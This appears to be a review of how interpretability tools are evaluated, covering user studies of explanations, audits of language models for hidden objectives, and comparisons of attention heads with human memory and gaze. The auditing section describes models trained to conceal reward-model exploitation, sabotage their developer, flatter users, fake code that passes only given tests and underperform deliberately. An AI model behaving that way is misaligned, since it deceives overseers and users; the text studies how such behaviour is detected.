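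Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of three explanations: a gradient-based heat map called SmoothGrad, a list of the training images that most influenced the decision, or scores from a method called TCAV. TCAV uses the model's internal activity to estimate how sensitive a class is to a concept the user chose, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

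| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who were not warned, because no group of them clearly rejected the faulty model. Among people who were warned, only the group given TCAV scores clearly rejected it.

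The explanations may still have raised some doubt about the faulty model, though a median rating of 3 wouldn't stop anyone from using it. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The list of training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, which looks more like general caution than detection of the fault. Without ratings of a sound model, researchers couldn't have told caution from detection.

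The study also shows why a warning matters. TCAV tests only the concepts that somebody thinks to test, and when Adebayo and colleagues left out the spurious signal, the scores for the remaining concepts did not reveal the fault. Heat maps often highlighted the tag in images that had it, even when the model wasn't using it. In the dog-breed task, the researchers compared maps from one method with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The average similarity was 0.88 for faulty models and 0.81 for sound ones, on a scale where 1 means identical, so someone who trusted these maps would have raised many false alarms.

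Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject, so the results may not hold for experienced engineers. The models were image classifiers without attention heads. A map of one head's attention could mislead people in the same way, by showing that the head attends to a tag when the model doesn't use the information from it, but this study doesn't show how often that happens.

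*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. Its evidence is a score for comparing explanation methods. The score concerns whether explanations contain a usable signal, but people could still fail to notice it.

Highlighting may be more useful to people who already know what kind of failure they want. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) found that highlighting influential words could cut by 35 per cent the time people needed to find adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a model fail. This is a benefit on a real safety task, but we would need a comparison with highlights on the wrong words to credit it to accurate highlighting, since any highlighting might encourage people to try small edits more systematically.

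### Searching for a hidden objective

Before releasing a language model, developers audit it for goals they didn't intend, which is a much bigger job than finding one shortcut in a dog classifier. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one such audit, of Claude Opus 4, which looked for hidden goals and excessive deference to users, among other things.

In the best-known test of human auditors, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this set-up and provides a copy of the model for others to audit.

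Three of the four teams found the objective, which is impressive because the model concealed it and nobody had told the teams where to look. But their success relied heavily on access to the training data, which the fourth team lacked. The data contained evidence of the objective, so a team could find the objective by searching text, without understanding any component of the model.

The experiment therefore shows that people can uncover a hidden objective if they have enough access, but not how much the internal tools contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the two kinds of access separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teams had these success rates:

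| | No training data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| No internal tools | 20% | 70% |
| Internal tools | 35% | 72% |

The internal tools would then add 15 percentage points for teams without the data but only 2 for teams with it, so they could be valuable to an outside auditor and nearly useless to the company that trained the model. Four teams are far too few to estimate these differences, and no team can repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

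A fair audit also needs benign models, just as Adebayo and colleagues needed sound classifiers. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. One person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag the two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, so this was easier than finding a concealed objective. Because the study tested a whole auditing process with only one auditor, it can't show which part of the process was responsible for the result.

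### Tools that use only the model's outputs

Access to a model's internals is worthwhile only if it reveals something that questioning the model would not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people, but the agent can repeat an audit without remembering the last one. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

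In every condition, the agent could chat with the model in the ordinary way. With nothing else, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most useful additions were three ways of prompting the model that don't involve looking inside it:

| Method | What it does | Agent writes the prompts | A second model generates many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion | has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | about 35% | 58.0% |
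| User sampling | has the model write the user's next message | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | supplies the first words of the model's reply | about 35% | 51.6% |

The internal tools included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to change its behaviour. They also included an activation oracle, a language model that describes internal states in words. On average, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest kinds of model, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they slightly lowered the agent's success rate on models with stronger training against confession.

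The three prompting methods beat ordinary chat only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent, not when the agent wrote its own. The comparison therefore doesn't hold effort constant, because the agent's own output had the same limit in every condition and the second model's work was additional. The researchers had also refined the internal tools, for example by filtering out incoherent results. The results show that the best prompting tools beat the best internal tools as the researchers had built them, but they don't show that a model's internals contain less information than its outputs.

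Text completion worked especially well on the models trained on documents, with success rates above 80 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues note that text completion matches the format of that training. A model that continues raw text may reproduce something close to the documents that taught it the behaviour, which would give the auditor some of the benefit of training data without access to it.

Whether an interpretability tool looks useful can depend on what it is compared with. For example, some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards features about regulation. The agent succeeded 15 times with generated text completions and 15 times with generated prefills. The autoencoder provided usable information,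 but an auditor with the prompting tools would hardly have needed it.

In another case, the autoencoder produced a relevant and accurate clue that was too hard for this auditing agent to use. The audited model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that would pass only the given tests. Some of the autoencoder's features concerned the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

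Methods that use only a model's outputs are a demanding comparison, but some evidence favours examining the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent the differences between a model's internal activity before and after specialised training. The agent inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. In another audit, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

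The same comparison matters for image explanations. Adebayo and colleagues describe a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) that found heat maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. None of the tools in AuditBench explains an attention head, so we can't tell from its results whether explaining one would help an auditor. But the results suggest that researchers should compare such an explanation with good prompting tools as well as with no help.

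### Teaching chess grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people something useful from inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Their explanations were concepts, each a direction in AlphaZero's internal state. They kept the concepts that another AI agent could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games.

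All four participants were grandmasters, and three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, among the strongest players in the world. They first solved puzzles in which the researchers had found the concepts to be prominent. Next, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles involving the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

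| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, they improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. Schut and colleagues also found that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but chose another, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

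Bau Lab classes this as an application-grounded evaluation, and it is hard to think of better-qualified participants. But the study had no comparison group. The final test used different puzzles from the first, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. The players could also have improved by getting used to AlphaZero's style, regardless of which concept the puzzles shared.

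The grandmasters didn't need to know anything about AlphaZero's internal state. They saw its outputs (positions, moves and calculations), and the concepts determined which positions they saw. A fair test of the concepts would give a second group of grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's positions and solutions, chosen without the concepts, and then give both groups the same final puzzles. If the second group improved as much as the first, the internal analysis would have contributed nothing to the teaching.

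Experts may be able to learn a lot from an AI's outputs alone. Bau Lab describes a study by Shin and colleagues (2023) of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, even though nobody had extracted concepts from AlphaGo for them. The study is observational, so other changes in the game may have contributed, but it makes the missing comparison group in the chess study more important.

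Schut and colleagues strengthened directions for familiar chess themes in AlphaZero's internal state, which improved its success on puzzles about those themes. This is evidence that the concepts affect AlphaZero's play. The grandmasters' scores couldn't have provided that evidence, because people can learn a useful idea from AlphaZero's moves even if the direction used to select those moves has no effect on its play.

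The same method could apply to attention heads. Researchers could select examples where one head has a strong effect and test whether people learn more from them than from other examples of the model's behaviour. But a direction in the whole internal state may combine the effects of many components, so the chess result doesn't show that examples chosen for a single head would teach people equally well.

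### Comparison groups for an attention head

Suppose ablation has shown that an induction head causes many of the wrong surnames in the model's letters. To test whether knowing this helps engineers, researchers could randomly assign them to five groups and give everyone the same model, the same faulty letters and one hour.

| What the group also receives | What comparing it with the first group tests |
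|---|---|
| A true explanation of the head | – |
| Nothing | whether the explanation helps at all |
| A note that the model tends to repeat earlier names | whether the head adds anything to a description of the behaviour |
| An equally detailed explanation that blames the wrong head | whether the explanation has to be true to help |
| A tool that generates many test letters | whether the explanation beats a good method that uses only outputs |

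Giving all the engineers equal time and equal access to the model removes two of the rival causes. The researchers could account for expertise by grouping the engineers by experience and randomising within each group, and for training data by withholding it from everyone or by running the experiment both with and without it.

Which repairs the engineers can make matters just as much. If they can edit only the prompt, the simple note will probably be as useful as the explanation, because both would lead them to remove the stray surname. An explanation of a particular head is more likely to prove useful if the engineers can also change the model, for instance by weakening that head's output. The researchers would then have to check each repair on letters that were already correct, since weakening an induction head could stop the model from repeating names when it should. They should also include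 some letters whose errors have another cause, to see whether engineers blame the head for those too.

The same groups would work for other tasks. For example, the study in which five medical experts sorted research articles with attention highlights could have compared their accuracy with that of experts who saw highlights from a different article.

A study of this kind would be large. Suppose each engineer attempts one repair, and 70 per cent of those with the true explanation succeed, compared with 45 per cent of another group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need 58 people in each of the five groups, or 290 in total. AI agents are much cheaper to recruit, and Sheshadri and colleagues could run 896 audits for each set of tools. Agents could help to choose which explanations to test with people, but they may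 ignore clues that an engineer would follow up, or read through pages of output that an engineer would give up on.

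## Comparing induction heads with human memory

Psychologists can't take a memory apart, so they infer how it works from regular patterns in what people remember. Some of these patterns are precise enough to plot as a curve, and a theory of memory has to reproduce that curve. Proponents of the third view of human studies argue that if an attention head produces the same curve, the theory that explains it in people may also describe what the head does.

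A theory of human recall is easier to refute than most labels for heads, because it predicts how strongly a head should respond to the word after a match, the word before it and the words two places away. A label such as "completes a pattern from something similar" fits almost any result. To compare heads with human memory, researchers need a linking hypothesis, a stated rule that maps a quantity in the model to a quantity measured in people. The choice of quantity matters a great deal for induction heads, because human recall looks similar to the attention scores of some heads but quite different from the probabilities that whole models output.

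### How people recall a list

In a free-recall experiment, participants study a list of words one at a time and then recall as many as they can, in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another that they studied at about the same time, which psychologists call temporal contiguity. They also move forwards through the list more often than backwards, a pattern called forward asymmetry.

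The standard measure of both is the conditional response probability. The lag of a transition is the list position of the next word recalled minus the position of the last one. For each lag, researchers divide the number of transitions a person made by the number that were available. Suppose someone studies A B C D E and recalls C, D, B:

| Lag | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
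| Available after C | – | A | B | D | E |
| Available after D | A | B | – | E | – |
| Transitions made | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional response probability | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Lag −1 was available only once because the person had already recalled C when she got to D. Counting only available transitions prevents a bias, since someone who has just recalled the last word on a list can't make a forward transition.

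Three recalled words are too few to draw conclusions about memory in general, so researchers average over many lists and people. Ji-An and colleagues use a curve from 171 participants in the existing PEERS dataset. The curve shows both contiguity and forward asymmetry, and it was sharper and more asymmetric for the best performers.

### A theory of recall based on drifting context

Polyn, Norman and Kahana published an influential explanation of these patterns in 2009, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR. It assumes that people store each word together with a context, a blurred record of what came just before it. The context is a vector that changes a little with every word:

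t(i) = ρ t(i−1) + β t_in(i)

Here t(i) is the context after word i, and t_in(i) is the input from that word. The number β sets how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps the context's length at 1. In the simplest version, the input during study is the word itself, and ρ = √(1 − β²). With β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8, the context after A B C contains 0.6 of C, 0.48 of B, about 0.38 of A and a trace of what came before the list. CMR stores this context with the next word, D.

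Recalling C then brings back two things, C itself and the context stored with it. A number γ sets the mixture:

t_in = (1 − γ) × C + γ × (context stored with C)

This input updates the current context by the same equation as before. CMR compares the updated context with the context stored with each word, and the closer the match, the more likely a person is to recall that word next. The table shows how closely the retrieved input matches each stored context, ignoring any context left over from earlier recalls.

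| Word (lag from C) | A (−2) | B (−1) | D (+1) | E (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only C itself returns (γ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Only the stored context returns (γ = 1) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Mixture (γ = 0.8) | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

C itself can cue only later items, because it entered only the contexts that came after it. The context stored with C cues earlier and later items equally, because it overlaps as much with B's context as with D's. Combining the two cues therefore produces both contiguity and forward asymmetry.

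How CMR recalls a list depends on its parameter values as well as its equation. If β = 1 and γ = 0, the context contains only the latest word, and CMR recalls the list in perfect order. Ji-An and colleagues set β to 0.7 and get a more human pattern, with occasional skips. Because CMR can produce both patterns, a good fit doesn't by itself show that a head resembles human memory, and the fitted values must also be similar to those that fit human recall.

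### How the theory maps to an induction head

Ji-An and colleagues noticed that retrieval in CMR has nearly the same form as attention. CMR keeps its associations between words and contexts in a matrix. When it multiplies this matrix by the current word f(k), the result is

Σ [f(i) · f(k)] t(i−1)

where the sum runs over the studied words f(i). In other words, CMR compares the current word with every studied word and uses the similarities to weight the stored contexts. The current word acts as a query, the studied words as keys and the contexts as values. The main difference from an ordinary attention head is that there is no softmax.

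They then matched CMR to Q-composition, the induction mechanism in which the earlier head's output feeds the query. The table shows how the two correspond when C appears again after A B C D E.

| Step | Q-composition induction head | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| What is stored with each word | its position | the context just before it |
| First match | the duplicate-token head matches the new C with the first C | the recalled C matches the studied C |
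| What this retrieves | the position of the first C | the context before the first C |
| Moving one place on | the induction head's query and key matrices convert this position to the next one | C enters the context, which then resembles the one stored with D |
| Second match | the position of D | the context stored with D |
| Output | a higher logit for D | a higher chance of recalling D |

CMR and an induction head could behave differently at the fourth step. CMR moves on by adding C to a blurred context, so the words near D also partly match. A head with exact information about position could move from C to D without favouring any of D's neighbours. The correspondence therefore doesn't guarantee that a head will show the gradual human pattern.

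CMR also updates its context one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process the positions in parallel. Ji-An and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models. The other induction mechanism, in which the earlier head feeds the keys, promotes the same next word without matching CMR step by step. Researchers can't tell from a head's attention curve alone which mechanism it uses, so they would have to trace its inputs.

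### Fitting CMR to attention heads

To measure the resemblance, Ji-An and colleagues gave models a random sequence of 100 common words twice. For each word in the second pass, they recorded a head's attention scores for the five positions on either side of the word's first occurrence, as well as for that occurrence itself. They averaged the scores by lag and treated the result like a human recall curve. They then searched for the CMR settings that fitted it best:

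CMR distance = average over lags of (CMR's value − head's score)² / variance of the head's scores

A head counted as similar to CMR if the distance was below 0.5. Many heads in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 small qualified, and the same was true in several other models, including versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Across 12 models, the 20 strongest induction heads had an average distance of 0.11. The fitted values of β were in a similar range to those from human data, so these heads were not just repeating the list in order.

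CMR has four adjustable parameters here and fits only 11 points, so Ji-An and colleagues compared it with a bell curve that also has four. The bell curve fit the same heads much worse, with an average distance of 1.0, but this may be partly because the fitting failed to find good settings for it. If the variance in the formula is the variance across lags, a flat line at the head's average score would also have a distance of 1, and a narrow bell centred on lag +1 should do better than that for a head with a sharp peak there.

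CMR also fits a duplicate-token head, whose attention peaks at lag 0. CMR can produce this peak because, in the mixture above, the context stored with C would match C itself at 0.80, more than any other word. Free recall doesn't test for the peak because the measure leaves out words a person has already recalled. Since CMR fits both duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which have different functions, it is hard to identify a head's function from its resemblance to human memory.

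Finally, Ji-An and colleagues ablated the 10 per cent of heads most similar to CMR and tested the models on 2,000 natural texts. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token than the 50th, which shows how much it gained from the additional context. Most models gained less after this ablation than after the same number of randomly chosen heads were ablated.

This suggests that the heads matter, but not that their similarity to human memory does. Some other property of the heads could be responsible, as Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge. An obvious candidate is copying, since many of the heads are induction heads, which copy useful text whether or not they also attend to the text around it. A researcher could test this by leaving a head's attention at lag +1 unchanged and removing the gradual falloff around it. If the model then used context less well, the human-like falloff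 would be contributing to that ability.

### What whole models recall

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) instead measured models' output probabilities. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the procedure from *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). Each prompt contained 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word from the middle of the list. The researchers recorded how likely each of the other words was to come next. They repeated this for 5,000 random orders to average out associations such as "blue" and "sky".

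People given one word from a list are most likely to recall the next one (lag +1), followed by those at lags −1, +2 and −2, and the likelihood declines gradually in both directions. Most of the models had no such decline. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Gemma had a sharp peak at lag +1, as did instruction-tuned Mistral. Their curves were almost flat elsewhere, though some rose slightly near the end of the list. Base Mistral peaked at lag 0, meaning that it tended to repeat the word it had just read. Llama's curve was nearly flat throughout.

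In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), several of the same researchers described induction heads as reminiscent of human recall. In the 2026 study, they suggest that the sharp peak is specific to transformers. CMR could reproduce the peak with β close to 1, but those settings describe someone who recites the list, which people don't usually do in free recall.

The peaks were also small in absolute terms. An even split among the 500 words would give each 0.2 per cent. Base Gemma gave the next word 7.1 per cent, but base Qwen gave it only 0.17 per cent, which is a peak only because the other words in the list received even less. One repeated word is weak evidence that a whole list is about to repeat. The labelling of GPT-2's heads showed that some induction heads respond mainly when several tokens in a row match, so such heads would contribute little here.

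Results from a second task confirm that the prompt matters. Bajaj and colleagues showed models 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, then asked them to copy a new list. Instruction-tuned Llama, whose results were nearly flat in the first task, gave the correct next letter 98 per cent of the time.

### Removing the induction heads

Bajaj and colleagues then removed from each model the 100 induction heads that attended most strongly to the token after an earlier match. For comparison, they removed 100 heads chosen at random from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability of the word at lag +1. For the instruction-tuned models, the first column shows the result with a single random head removed, which should be close to the intact model.

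| Model | Intact or nearly intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, base | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

Removing induction heads lowered every peak, while removing random heads usually raised it. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally compete with the induction heads or dilute their effect. The gap between the last two columns therefore exaggerates the induction heads' contribution, because part of it comes from removing those other heads. Comparing against the intact model is fairer, and still shows a large effect in Mistral, Qwen and Gemma.

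Base Gemma is the exception. It had the largest peak, and removing 100 random heads nearly eliminated it. Removing 30 heads gave a clearer contrast, with a peak of 0.2 per cent without the induction heads and 2.2 per cent without the random ones. Caution is also needed because most heads in these models had fairly similar induction scores, so the 100 "induction heads" were less distinct from the rest than the name suggests.

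In the copying task, instruction-tuned Llama chose the correct next letter 28 per cent of the time after losing 50 induction heads, compared with 90 per cent after losing 50 random ones. But when base Llama lost 25 heads, it did slightly better without the induction heads (54 per cent) than without the random ones (46 per cent). The results are good evidence that induction heads help models repeat a list in order, but they don't suggest that the models' recall is like human recall.

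### How attention can look human when the output does not

The two studies seem to disagree, but they measured different things. Ji-An and colleagues fitted CMR to attention scores before the softmax. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, it can turn a gradual decline into a spike. Here is an invented example:

| Lag | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Attention weight | 0.2% | 0.7% | 97.3% | 1.8% |
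| Same score divided by 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Attention weight | 19% | 21% | 35% | 24% |

Both rows of scores have the same shape, but only the second gives weights that resemble human recall. Ji-An and colleagues noticed that the heads' scores differ in scale from human recall data. Their fitting procedure adjusts the scale, so a head can have a low CMR distance even if almost all of its attention is on one word.

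Ji-An and colleagues picked out the heads that fitted CMR best, whereas the output probabilities depend on all the heads and the MLPs. The random removals suggest that some non-induction heads counteract the induction heads. The prompts also differed, since one study repeated a whole list and the other repeated a single word.

Some heads may therefore have human-like attention scores in models whose recall isn't human-like. To find out where the resemblance disappears, researchers could run the same models on the same prompts and plot three measures against lag for each head: its attention scores, its attention weights and its direct effect on the logit of the word at that lag. If the scores declined gradually but the weights didn't, the decline in scores would have little influence on what the head passes on. If the direct effect also declined gradually but the model's final output didn't,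 other components would be cancelling the decline.

### Readers of a whole novel

The induction-head studies used human results from earlier experiments. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) collected new ones for *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*. They recruited 97 people who had finished *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days, showed them pairs of 50-word passages from the novel, and asked which passage in each pair came first. Two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, judged the same pairs with the entire novel in their prompt.

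People's accuracy was close to chance when the passages were near each other and improved when they were far apart. The models showed the same effect. The smaller model's accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's at any distance, although this doesn't prove that the two were equally accurate.

The two main explanations for this pattern are that readers remember roughly when they read each passage, or that they work out the order from the plot. Pink and colleagues tested the second explanation by shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroys the plot. The models' accuracy hardly changed, so the models didn't depend on the plot. It isn't reasonable to ask people to read a shuffled novel, so we don't know whether shuffling would lower their accuracy.

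Pink and colleagues then looked for the source of the models' ability. In each model, they found one head that stored a time code, a single direction along which its values changed steadily through the text. When a passage reappeared in the question, the head attended to the original passage and retrieved its code. When the researchers removed this direction from that head alone, and only while the model processed the two passages in the question, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent, to near chance. Strengthening the direction raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9 per cent.

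These interventions are strong evidence for the explanation, and that evidence does not depend on the human results. The human results show that people and models find the same distances difficult, but people might succeed by following the plot while the models use a time code. Results for individual pairs would be more informative. If people tended to confuse the pairs for which the head's time codes were most alike, the human data would start to support a claim about the head. Pink and colleagues list agreement on individual pairs as future work.

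### Attention as memory retrieval in reading

Researchers have made a similar comparison with the memory people use to understand a sentence. According to the theory of cue-based retrieval, readers can keep only a few items in mind at once, so they must retrieve earlier words when they need them. When a reader reaches "are", for example, she searches her memory for a plural subject. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", she sometimes retrieves "cabinets" by mistake, because it is plural even though it isn't the subject. So readers slow down less at the ungrammatical "are" in this sentence than in one that begins "The key to the cabinet are".

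Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, compared this search with attention. A query resembles the reader's cues, and the keys resemble the features of the words in memory. They found attention patterns consistent with this kind of interference in specialised heads of GPT-2. They also proposed attention entropy as a measure of how uncertain the retrieval is:

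entropy = −Σ a(j) log₂ a(j)

where a(j) is the attention weight on earlier word j. With four earlier words and equal weights, the entropy is 2 bits. If one word receives 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, it is only 0.24 bits. The linking hypothesis is that people read more slowly when a model's attention is more spread out.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, tested this on ordinary texts. In one dataset, 181 people pressed a key to reveal each word of a story. In the other, researchers tracked the eyes of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler measured the entropy of the attention weights and how much the weights shift from one word to the next. They adjusted the weights for the size of the vectors that the heads pass on, since a word with a large weight but a small vector may contribute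 almost nothing. Their analysis accounted for word length, frequency and surprisal, which is GPT-2's estimate of how unexpected a word is. The table shows the predicted increase in reading time for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

| Data | Attention measure | Effect of attention | Effect of surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses | entropy | 6.87 ms | 2.56 ms |
| Key presses | shift | 6.59 ms | 2.82 ms |
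| Eye movements | entropy | not significant | 4.22 ms |
| Eye movements | shift | 1.05 ms | 3.81 ms |

Oh and Schuler chose the best measures on one part of the data and tested them on another, which makes the results more convincing. But the entropy measure failed on the eye-tracking data. The measures also combined all the heads in GPT-2's last layer, so even a perfect prediction of reading times wouldn't show what any one head does.

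*A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) raised a more basic objection. If every head in GPT-2 small retrieves something from memory, the model performs 144 retrievals per word, whereas people perform only one or two according to the theory. Timkey and Linzen therefore built a model with a single head and compared it with people's judgments, in an experiment, of whether a verb was a plausible continuation. They linked the two by assuming that the chance of noticing an error equals the verb's attention to the true subject divided by its attention to the subject and the distracting noun combined.

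The model's attention matched the human effects in direction but not in size. It attended less to the subject when another noun matched the verb in number, as in the "cabinets" example, or in meaning, as with "knife" in "The drawer with the knife cuts". When there was no matching distractor, people rejected the implausible verb 75 to 90 per cent of the time, whereas the formula gave 53 to 56 per cent. Distractors that matched in number also affected the model's attention more than those that matched in meaning, while people showed no such difference. Surprisal showed no such difference either, so the model's predictions matched people better than its attention did.

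Timkey and Linzen also applied their formula to GPT-2's specialised heads. One responded to distractors that matched in number but not to those that matched in meaning, and another did the reverse. People respond to both kinds of distractor. A researcher who looked at only one of these heads could report a partial match with human memory, but which part matched would depend on the head she chose.

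More recent work suggests that ordinary attention isn't the best model of a reader's memory. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) compared a plain transformer with one that builds a sentence's grammatical structure as it reads. Entropy from the plain transformer improved predictions of reading times by 35.2 in log-likelihood, while entropy from the grammar-building model improved them by 96.3. The larger gain suggests that readers retrieve phrases as well as individual words.

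A plain transformer may also remember more than human readers do. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) reports that transformers fit reading times better when their attention favours recent words. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) reports similar gains from making attention decay exponentially and from limiting a model to the last few words. These studies used human data to decide how a model's memory should work, so they can't establish what a head in an unmodified model does. To establish that, a researcher would have to predict which head's attention should track reading times at verbs, compare that head with the others, and then ablate it to check whether the model loses track of the subject.

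## Whether heads that resemble human gaze or brain activity do the model's work

Researchers can record people's gaze and brain activity while they read a text or solve a puzzle, then search a model for attention heads that behave similarly on the same material. According to *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), researchers often take such a match as evidence that brain and model compute something in common, but they rarely check whether the matching parts of the model matter to its output. In principle, they can check this by removing a matching head. If the head resembles people because it carries out a step that the task needs, the model should do worse without it.

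### Comparing attention with eye fixations

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Each rest is a fixation, and the fixations on a word add up to its total reading time. For the model, researchers add up or average the attention that each word receives. They usually compare the two with Spearman's rank correlation, which asks only whether both put the words in the same order. Here is an invented example:

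| Word | The | film | was | surprisingly | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time (ms) | 60 | 210 | 90 | 380 | 300 |
| Rank | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention | 5% | 15% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Rank | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Only the order of the weights matters, so a head that gave every word almost 20 per cent of its attention would also score 0.9 if the tiny differences fell in the same order. For images, researchers rank small squares of the picture instead of words.

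### Early comparisons

In 2016, a year before the first transformer, Das, Agrawal and colleagues tested networks that answered questions about photographs (*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*). They measured human attention with a mouse instead of an eye tracker. About 800 online workers saw blurred photographs and sharpened the parts they needed to answer a question. A second group answered 78.7 per cent of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened images, compared with 80.0 per cent from the originals, so the workers had mostly sharpened enough of each image.

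The networks' attention correlated with these human maps at 0.25 to 0.26, while maps from two people correlated with each other at 0.62. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer scored much higher than the networks, at 0.50. Its advantage came largely from favouring the middle of the picture, where people tend to look anyway. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that didn't favour the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best network's to 0.11.

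Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, compared model attention with eye-tracking data from 12 people who read film reviews to judge their sentiment and Wikipedia sentences to find relations such as who was born where. Averaging the heads in the last layer of BERT, RoBERTa or T5 gave weak or no correlation with reading time. A method called attention flow gave correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. It treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and calculates how much could flow from each word to the top layer. Because it combines heads from many layers, the result doesn't show whether any single head resembles human gaze. On the film reviews, ranking words by how rare they are in English matched human gaze better than attention flow did.

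Brandl and colleagues also tested whether a ranking that resembles gaze picks out the words a model needs. They fed words to a trained BERT classifier one at a time, in order of supposed importance, and measured how quickly its confidence in the right answer rose. The best rankings came from two small networks whose importance scores had matched gaze less closely than attention flow had. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the small networks had trained only on the task and concentrated their scores on fewer words, but it shows that a ranking can match gaze more closely without being better at identifying the words the classifier needs.

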